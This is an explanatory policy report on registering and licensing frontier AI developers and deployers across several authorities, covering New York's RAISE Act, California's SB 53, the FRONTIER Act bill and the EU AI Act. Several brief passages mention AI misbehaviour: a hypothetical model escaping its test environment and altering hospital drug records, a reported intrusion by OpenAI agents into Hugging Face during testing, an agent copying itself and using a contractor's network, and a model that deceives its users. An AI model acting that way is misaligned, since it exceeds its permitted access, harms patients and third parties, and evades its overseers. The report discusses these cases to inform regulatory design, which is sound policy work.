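# Registering and licensing frontier AI developers and deployers when several authorities share the job

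## What registration, licensing and shared oversight mean

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to keep track of an industry. A company that must register gives an authority specified information in order to operate, and the authority does not judge whether the company is fit to do so. A company that needs a licence must first satisfy the authority, which can refuse. Stockbrokers, hospitals and laboratories that handle dangerous germs have long been subject to one or the other. Since 2023 legislators and researchers, many of them in the United States, have debated whether to extend these tools to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. New York has adopted registration, and from 1 January 2027 the largest of these companies must register to operate in the state. No single regulator is in charge of AI in New York or in most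 other places. The authority that keeps the register works alongside attorneys general, trade and security agencies, and the regulators of banks, hospitals and other users of AI.

### Four degrees of control

Legislators use these terms loosely, so the examples below follow one invented company, Northmere, from the weakest government power to the strongest. Northmere has trained a large model and wants to sell access to it.

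Under a duty of notification, Northmere operates as it likes but must tell an authority when certain events happen. New York, for example, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* lists what the report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. The authority learns of the event only after it happens, and Northmere needs no approval from it beforehand. If Northmere is a large developer and fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The weakness is that an official who receives no report cannot tell whether the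 company had no incidents or failed to report them.

Registration closes part of that gap, because Northmere has to file before anything goes wrong. The authority learns that Northmere exists, who owns it and whom to contact. It can return an incomplete form, but it can't refuse to register the company because its model looks dangerous. If Northmere doesn't register, it is operating unlawfully even if its model causes no harm, and in New York the fine is $1,000 a day.

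Some proposals for registration go well beyond a list of names. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers disclose to the government, in confidence, the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of each large model. It would also be illegal for anyone to use an unregistered model, so Northmere's own customers would ask it for proof of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would, at a minimum, lose its registration. Registration then starts to resemble a licence, because an official who can strike Northmere off, and so make its product illegal to use, could end the business. However, the official could do this only because of problems with the information Northmere filed, even if the model itself was bad.

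Under a licensing system, Northmere must show the authority that it meets a standard. The authority may refuse permission or grant it with limits, such as allowing sales only to customers whose identity the company has checked. It may also suspend or withdraw permission later, for example if Northmere breaks the conditions. Selling without a licence is an offence in itself. The authority learns far more than a registrar does, because Northmere needs its permission and so has a reason to open its files. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raised the possibility of licensing the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development too. A deployment licence lets the authority block the release of a model that examiners have been able to test, whereas a development licence would let it block training before there is a model to test, when it has only plans,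 forecasts and the company's past conduct to go on.

A charter is the strictest form of control on this scale. It creates or remakes a company on terms the authority sets, whereas a licence permits an existing company to do something. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, charters American national banks and then supervises them. If Northmere were chartered, it would need approval for its owners, directors and business plan. Examiners would routinely inspect its records, and its board alone could not decide to enter a new line of business. If the company defied them, officials could go beyond a fine or a ban and put it into receivership. None of the AI laws and bills described below goes this far.

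Whether an authority may refuse an applicant, and on what grounds, distinguishes licensing from registration more reliably than a scheme's label does. New York's statute calls its registration document a "disclosure statement". The best-known American licensing proposal, which the Office of Senator Blumenthal published in 2023, uses the word "licensing" in its heading but says companies "should be required to register" with an oversight body.

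### Frontier models, developers and deployers

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Companies train foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on broad data, and users can adapt them to many tasks. The word "could" matters because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and much of what a regulator might want has to happen before then. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise to put into law, and suggested using the amount of computation that goes into training as a first approximation.

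Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New York's threshold, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it; 20,000 such chips running continuously would need about two months. Compute appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before training begins, when it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a proxy for danger. As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, better data and better algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation.

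The developer is the company that trains the model or substantially modifies it. The deployer is the company that uses the model or offers it to others. One company can be both, as Northmere is when it trains its model and sells access to it. A hospital that buys that access to summarise patients' notes is only a deployer. Legal definitions of "deploy" vary, however, so a business needs to read the definition in each law to know whether it is covered. In New York's frontier law, to "deploy" is to make a model available to a third party, which covers Northmere but not the hospital. In a separate New York bill on automated decisions (available on LegiPlex, a database of legislation), to "deploy" is to use a high-risk decision system, which would cover the hospital if it used one to decide who receives care.

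### Why several authorities share the job

Existing agencies already hold much of the relevant power, but it is divided among them. Hadfield and colleagues named three candidates to house their proposed American registry: the Department of Commerce, which handles technology standards and export controls; the Department of Energy; and the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for critical infrastructure. Each had a plausible claim, but none covered the whole subject. Such partial powers can still be strong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. Congress had passed no AI licensing law, yet the directive restricted who could use a frontier model, much as a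 licence condition would.

Sector regulators also oversee how AI is used in their industries. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans still answers to its bank supervisor, and a hospital still answers to the health authorities. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that a single new "super-regulator" would risk redundant, ambiguous or conflicting jurisdiction, because companies use AI so widely and so many agencies already have a role. That is a good argument against giving everything to one body, but it is less useful for deciding who should oversee the training of a general-purpose model, which happens before any bank or hospital uses it and which a sector regulator may have no power over. A coverage gap exists when no authority has power over some conduct, or when each authority leaves it to another. An overlap exists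 when two or more authorities have power over the same conduct, and an industry can have both gaps and overlaps.

In a federation, states can add another layer of regulation. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a technology trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker notes that New York put its new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, while California gave oversight to its Office of Emergency Services. Because each state sets its own rules, the same critical safety incident can have two reporting deadlines, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

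Even within New York, several bodies share the work. The new office, DIGIT, keeps the list of developers. The attorney general sues developers that break the main duties, and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how each company assesses and limits severe risks.

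Politicians and industry groups disagree about whether Congress should override state AI rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington where the head of the trade group CCIA complained that states could adopt different definitions of AI products and leave companies unsure what applied to them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep matters such as fraud and children's safety online. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1, in July 2025, to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jurisdiction is also disputed within Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied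 against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. For the foreseeable future, a designer has to assume that several authorities will share the job, and may want to name a lead authority, meaning one body that coordinates a case in which several have powers.

### From the proposals of 2023 to the laws of 2026

The idea entered American politics on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that the government should consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He did not distinguish licensing from registration, and for a while most people didn't either. Several senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham and Cory Booker, supported a new federal agency for AI, according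 to the law firm Pillsbury.

Two papers in July distinguished registration from licensing. Anderljung and colleagues treated registration and reporting as a way to give regulators visibility into the industry, and licensing as one option for making companies comply with safety standards. Hadfield and colleagues proposed starting with a registry alone, which they said need not bring any other substantive requirement. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them about their models, and should find out more before deciding what to forbid.

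Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing, the stronger tool, in a framework published in September 2023. An independent body would have licensed developers of sophisticated general-purpose models on condition that they maintained programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. It could also have audited applicants and might have shared enforcement with state attorneys general. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of that year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, but no federal licensing law followed.

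Support for strict AI regulation weakened in the meantime. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) questioned whether either registration or licensing was feasible. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and included a provision for shutting models down completely. Registration, the milder proposal, still had supporters, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) again urged national governments to set up central databases of frontier models. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he this time asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

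California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December and a final amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It resembles California's law but adds a duty to register. Illinois followed with SB 315, which makes independent audits compulsory. CSIS sees a process of selection in which the heaviest bills failed and the ones closest to what companies already did became law. That seems to describe what legislators could pass, but it is not evidence that the lighter rules work, since New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027.

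Some lawmakers still propose stronger controls. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could stop a developer's work, as a licensing authority could, but the developer would not have needed permission to start. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but a Republican president can veto what they pass, and the FRONTIER Act's two principal sponsors no longer agree on how far it should override state law.

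### What a designer has to decide

A government must first decide which companies have to register, and whether the duty falls on developers alone or also on some deployers. The next questions are which authority keeps the register, which one leads when several have powers, and what they can learn from industries where divided oversight failed. The government must also decide what the register contains and which parts the public may read. Since companies fill in their own forms, someone must find false entries and companies that never filed, and look into the past conduct of those on the register. If the government also licenses companies, it needs grounds for granting, limiting and withdrawing licenses, and if it relies on outside auditors for evidence, it must decide who may act as one. When authorities share enforcement, two may pursue the same company for the same act, or each may wait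 for the other.

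## Deciding which developers and deployers must register

A government must decide what to register before it can decide who must register. It could register companies, models, deployed systems (a model plus the software and setting in which someone uses it), or AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf). New York registers companies. The other three options each have advantages, but each would leave a different gap in the register.

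### Company, model, system or agent

Hadfield and colleagues wanted a register of models. Its main merit is that an official who hears of an accident can look up the product involved. But someone has to decide when a changed model counts as new. Developers fine-tune old models, join several together and add "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task. Requiring a new entry for every change would overwhelm the registrar with filings. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that some serious risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a very capable model that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker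 one that has it, and the danger would come from using the two together.

A register of deployed systems shows where AI affects people, for example which agencies use it to assess benefit claims. It doesn't cover training or anything else a developer does with a model before selling it. It can also grow very large. Ball and Ramakrishnan give HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, as a cautionary example. The bill would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

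AI agents are even harder to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI app fix a slow internet connection. The app makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and send out cheap, short-lived agents. Three months later, the FBI asks why the house has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can say which AI was responsible or even how many there were. The paper proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AIs. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate so that officials could trace the action to a human owner. Officials would therefore still have a company to look for, even under a scheme designed for agents.

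Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company from the start, mainly because models and their abilities change too fast. Rules about models usually rely on training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its ability to new training methods and to the time it spent working on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations. A law could instead cover any model with certain dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them. Companies change more slowly, and legislators without technical training can understand a company's spending.

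The two authors also think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug, because its safety depends on constant monitoring by the company that runs it. A drug that leaves the factory safe usually stays safe whatever its maker does next, but a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a sound product dangerous overnight. They suggest, as an example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

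If costs fall far enough, a small company well behind the frontier could train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and an authority would see no sign of it in the company's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. Their case for registering companies is still strong, since an authority needs somebody to question and, if necessary, to fine. It is a weaker case against using compute to select those companies, and they themselves accept a mixed design in which training one large model brings the whole company under the law.

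### Five tests for coverage

New York uses such a mixed test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to train one and intends to use that many. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and must register, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All revenue counts, including from groceries or advertising. Smaller frontier developers don't register, but they must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. The Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York. It exempts academic research on AI at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

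California's SB 53 has the same two tests (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). California has no register, so the tests instead determine which companies must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a spending test to the revenue test. A "large" developer must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer must have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates, and companies would recalculate them on the first day of each month. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year, and a very large one would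 also be assessed by a licensed independent verification organisation.

In June, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposed a test that would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. It has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as a private, early version of the June ideas, so its thresholds could still change.

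*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no money test for these models. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The law applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

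### Three firms under the five tests

Three hypothetical firms, all selling in New York, California and the EU, show how much these tests differ. Northmere trained its latest model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earned $8 billion last year and $15 billion over three years, and spent $24 billion on AI over the same three years. Quillon is an investor-funded research laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It spent $4 billion a year for three years and earned $40 million in total over that period. Tarnbrook trains nothing from scratch. It takes an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for hospitals with 10^24 more. It earns $800 million a year from the fine-tuned model and spends $100 million a year on AI.

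| Rule | Test | Northmere | Quillon | Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, duty to register | Over 10^26 operations and over $500m revenue last year | Yes | No | Probably not |
| California SB 53, "large" developer | Same as New York | Yes | No | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act bill, "large" | Over 10^26, and over $50m revenue and at least $1bn spending in 36 months | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act bill, "very large" | Over 10^26, and over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn spending in 36 months | Yes | No | No |
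| Same bill, "large", if it joined revenue and spending with "or" | Over 10^26, and either over $50m revenue or at least $1bn spending in 36 months | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25, and either over $500m AI revenue or over $1bn research spending a year | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, duty to notify | Over 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Quillon falls outside both tiers of the FRONTIER Act bill because its revenue is $10 million below the lower tier's minimum, even though it has spent more than the higher tier requires. New York wouldn't register Quillon either, although the company would have to report critical safety incidents there. Legislators add revenue tests to spare small companies, and SB 53's upper tier is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources when investors pay for the research.

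The bill would cover Quillon if its two money tests were joined by "or" instead of "and". But Tarnbrook would then pass the money tests too, because it earned $2.4 billion over three years against a threshold of only $50 million, and whether the bill covered it would depend entirely on how officials count its compute. An "or" works better with a high revenue threshold, as in Anthropic's proposal. Putting an "or" between compute and revenue would be absurd, because every supermarket chain with sales above $500 million would have to register as an AI developer. For a register, the best of these designs seems to be a compute test combined with a choice of revenue or spending. The revenue test would cover companies with many customers, and the spending test would add any company that has a powerful model but hardly any customers yet.

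Whether each law or proposal covers Tarnbrook depends on how it treats a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. New York and California both count the original training run towards a model's total compute, so the model Tarnbrook sells is a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Tarnbrook has used only a hundredth of the required amount. The FRONTIER Act bill leaves those words out, so the original developer's compute might count towards a fine-tuner's total. The bill as written doesn't cover Tarnbrook only because the company has spent too little. Under Anthropic's proposal, the answer depends on whether a company that fine-tunes a model "develops" it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if it uses more than a third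 of the original training compute, and Tarnbrook used half a per cent.

### How a company crosses the line

A company can come under one of these laws, or drop out, without releasing a new product, for example when its ownership changes. If a technology company with $100 billion in sales took control of Quillon, Quillon would have to register in New York because of their combined revenue, even if it trained and sold nothing more. An investor that bought a large stake without gaining control would not trigger this requirement.

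Companies may also try to avoid registration by splitting themselves up. New York's definition of an affiliate includes any company that controls another, directly or through intermediaries, and any company under the same control. Its definition of a "person" includes groups acting in concert, which should make it hard to divide one training run among several firms. The FRONTIER Act bill defines affiliates more narrowly, perhaps by accident. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a direct parent and its subsidiary are not affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that splitting would work for long, because bank regulators and courts already have tests for common control, and because there are so few frontier companies that an attempt would be obvious.

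Further training can also put a developer over the threshold. A model initially trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, takes it above. Such later training accounted for perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total computing in 2025, according to industry observers whom Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, and many expected the share to grow. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. A developer may also use one model to write training data for another, and a law may or may not count the computing used to produce that data. If two states answer these questions differently, the same model can be a frontier model in one and not in the other.

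Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which gives the smaller model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version doesn't mention distillation. This hardly matters if Northmere distils its own model, because Northmere is on the register anyway. But a separate company that distils Northmere's model can stay off the register, however many customers it has, as long as it uses less than 10^26 operations itself.

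As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A register of companies would be much shorter, since one developer may train many models. Falling prices have the opposite effect on a threshold set in dollars of training cost. California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's December 2025 text both had a $100 million cost test, so as prices fell, a developer could have trained the same model for less and no longer been covered.

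### Who may move the line

Most of these thresholds will need changing, and in most places only the legislature can change them. New York's DIGIT office can make rules to carry out the Act and must recommend updates in its annual reports, but the Act gives it no express power to alter the figures. In California the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those are useful standards for any threshold. A company can easily tell before training whether it will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders will find this hard to verify because usually only the developer knows how much compute it used. Audited revenue is easier for outsiders to check.

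The FRONTIER Act bill would give the decision to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This limit fits oddly with the rest of the clause, which requires the Under Secretary to aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. As algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous model needs less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. The limit protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach. A legislature with the same worry could instead allow changes in both directions and require a long notice period for reductions. The bill already delays any increase by at least 180 days.

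The EU authorized the Commission to raise or lower its compute threshold. Anthropic suggested that an agency review the criteria every year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. It also suggested that governments might eventually add a test based on what models can do.

The right threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register above a cost or compute threshold has little downside, even though both measures are rough proxies for risk, because the government learns much more about the industry and developers only have to file. On the paper's view, a government should carefully weigh the benefits and drawbacks before using such a threshold to restrict deployment. That distinction is sound, and it favours a low threshold for registration and a higher one for licensing. Registration can still cost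 developers money, though. New York divides the cost of running its scheme among the large developers, and a lower threshold would make much smaller firms pay part of it.

### Registering deployers

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to register only if they are public authorities or act on behalf of one. Before using a high-risk system, they must register themselves and their use of it in an EU database. High-risk systems include many of those that assess benefit claims, grade students or sort job applicants. An authority may not use a high-risk system that its provider hasn't registered. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. The high-risk category depends on how a system is used rather than how powerful the model is, so it can include a simple scoring program but usually not a frontier model that tidies up an agency's letters.

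The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. Public bodies' duty to register should in practice be delayed too, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

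The Commission had also wanted to end registration for systems that are on the law's high-risk list but that their providers judge harmless. It failed, so providers must still register these systems, though with less information. If a provider wrongly decides that its benefits-scoring tool is not high-risk, the public agency using it may register nothing, and the provider's entry will be the only record of the tool in the database.

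New York does not require private deployers of frontier models to file. The National Law Review notes that buying an AI product does not by itself make a business a developer. The Act's penalty clause mentions any person who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act never defines that term, and only large frontier developers have a duty to file. China, by contrast, requires filings from some services built on another firm's model.

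The case for registering private deployers is strongest for open models, which anyone can download. Tarnbrook's hospitals use a model whose original developer may not know they use it. If researchers discover that the model can be made to leak patients' records, no authority has a list of the companies to warn. A deployer can also make a model more capable than it was when the developer tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves observe that a system's abilities increasingly come from its scaffolding and from the computing power that runs it, and a large deployer may control both.

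However, there are far more deployers than developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect paperwork to deter some businesses from using AI and to push decisions about it up to senior managers, whereas new technologies tend to spread best when more junior staff experiment with them. Deployers would also struggle to answer the most important questions. For example, if a model has learned in training to deceive its users, a hospital has little chance of detecting it. The hospital also already has a regulator that can ask what software it uses.

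These objections are convincing against a register of everyone who uses a frontier model, but weaker against a narrower one. A government could register only the companies that run frontier models on computers they control, above a stated amount of computing power, and leave developers to keep records of the customers who buy access from them. Tarnbrook would then have to register if it runs the model itself on a large enough scale, but its hospitals would not.

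## Dividing the work among several authorities

Once Northmere has registered, some authority has to read its filings, investigate incidents and decide how to respond, and legislators can give these jobs to different authorities. Suppose a Northmere model used only for the company's own research escapes its test environment and alters a New York hospital's drug records, leading a nurse to give a patient the wrong dose. The way legislators have divided the work determines where Northmere has to report this and whether the office that reads the report can act on it.

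### Five ways to divide the work

A legislature can divide the work by function, giving each body one stage. Northmere reports to a registration office, which reviews the report and passes it to a prosecutor. The prosecutor investigates and decides whether to sue, and a court sets the penalty. Each body can then hire the people it needs, such as engineers to read technical filings and litigators to argue cases. But cases can be missed or dropped at each stage. If the office notices 70% of violations and refers 80% of those, and the prosecutor acts on 80% of the referrals, only about 45% of violations reach a court.

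If the authorities divide the work by sector, the hospital reports to the health regulator, which investigates how the records system failed and can order the hospital to change it. The regulator knows how a hospital works and what a wrong dose can do, but it may have no power over Northmere and may never have heard of the model. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that AI companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released, so no bank or hospital regulator would have come across it.

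Authorities can also divide the work by territory. Each state or country where the model operates then receives its own report, runs its own investigation and reaches its own decision, so no single governor or agency can suppress the case. However, Northmere's lawyers have to describe the same event several times on different forms, and two authorities may reach opposite conclusions about it.

A lead authority spares the company much of this. Northmere files once, and the lead authority sends copies to the others, runs the investigation and drafts the decision. EU data protection law works roughly this way for companies operating in several countries. The authority where the company has its main European establishment takes the lead and shows its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't settle an objection, a board of all the national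 authorities decides.

The powers of the other authorities vary widely between such schemes. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi described a range of arrangements. The weakest lets one agency choose whether to consult another. Stronger rules require it to consult, or to respond publicly to the other agency's comments, but a lead authority still need not follow the advice. The strongest arrangement bars an agency from acting until the others agree, which gives each of them a veto.

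The fifth way is for one authority to recognise another's rules or decisions. New York's law allows this for incident reports, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. DIGIT, the state's AI office, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. Northmere could then tell DIGIT that it intended to follow the federal rule, and DIGIT would treat it as complying with the state's. Northmere would still have to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sent the original to the federal government. If it broke the federal rule, it would also be breaking New York's, and the state's attorney general could sue. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

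### Who does what in December 2026

Most real arrangements combine several of these designs. The table lists the main bodies in three jurisdictions, except the courts that review their decisions.

| Body | What it receives | What it investigates | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: DIGIT | Registrations, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Incident reports and registrations | Fines for missing or false registrations |
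| New York: attorney general | Reports that DIGIT passes on, complaints from employees | Breaches of AI, consumer and data security law | Whether to sue |
| California: Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Incident reports | No penalties |
| California: attorney general | Complaints from employees | Breaches of SB 53 and consumer law | Whether to sue |
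| US: CAISI | Models that developers volunteer for testing | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Nothing binding |
| US: Commerce Department's export officials | Applications for export licences | Suspected smuggling and diversion | Whether to permit or restrict exports |
| EU: AI Office | Notifications of powerful models, reports of serious incidents | General-purpose models, and systems their developers build on them | Orders and fines, through the European Commission |
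| EU: national market surveillance authorities | Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | Most other AI systems in their own country | Corrections, withdrawal from the market, penalties |
| UK: sector regulators | Whatever existing sector law requires | Companies in their own sector | Whatever existing sector law allows |

New York divides the work mainly by function. According to Jones Walker, the Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. DIGIT is new and small, however. The local radio station WRFA reported in September 2026 that DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act, and that more would join over the following weeks and months. Staff from the department, the state's technology office and its homeland security division were already helping to implement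 the Act.

DIGIT can fine a company that doesn't register or files false information, after giving it notice and a hearing. For other breaches, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the attorney general has to go to court. DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers submit and may review those from the public. It "shall consider" sending incident reports to the attorney general, "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to send any.

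The attorney general has other ways to hear about Northmere. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the new unit, ASSET, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to other investigations in the office. The attorney general has also encouraged employees of AI companies to submit complaints. A Northmere engineer could therefore report the hospital incident even if the company told DIGIT nothing, so the attorney general depends less on DIGIT than New York's arrangement suggests on paper. The unit has yet to prove itself, and in late November it was still looking for lawyers, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

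If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Northmere must quickly warn an appropriate authority, which may be a third body such as the police. It must still report the incident to DIGIT, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains.

California splits the job similarly. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53. An emergency office has plenty of experience coordinating disaster response, but probably less than a bank supervisor has in examining a company's records. SB 53 also pre-empts new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

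States have begun to coordinate with each other. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) describes a bipartisan task force that the Attorney General Alliance launched in November 2025, led by the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah. It is meant to be a standing forum for identifying new AI problems and developing basic safeguards, especially for children. OpenAI and Microsoft are partners, which brings in expertise but also means officials work with companies they may one day sue. The task force doesn't transfer confidential filings between states. Narayan suggests that New York could do that through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, without waiting for a new law.

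No federal law requires Northmere to register as an AI developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities, and CSIS lists agreements that let CAISI examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements are voluntary, as is the framework for early government access that the president created by executive order in June 2026. If CAISI found that Northmere's model was good at hacking hospitals, it could tell the company and other agencies, but it couldn't stop the release. The Commerce Department also administers export controls, which can bind a company immediately, as they did Anthropic in June 2026.

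Other federal bodies hold much of the knowledge that CAISI needs. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, for example, requires secrets that no ordinary testing office keeps. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore proposes ordering national security agencies to support CAISI's evaluations with staff and data. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes a related federal effort to share information about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure, with roles for CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

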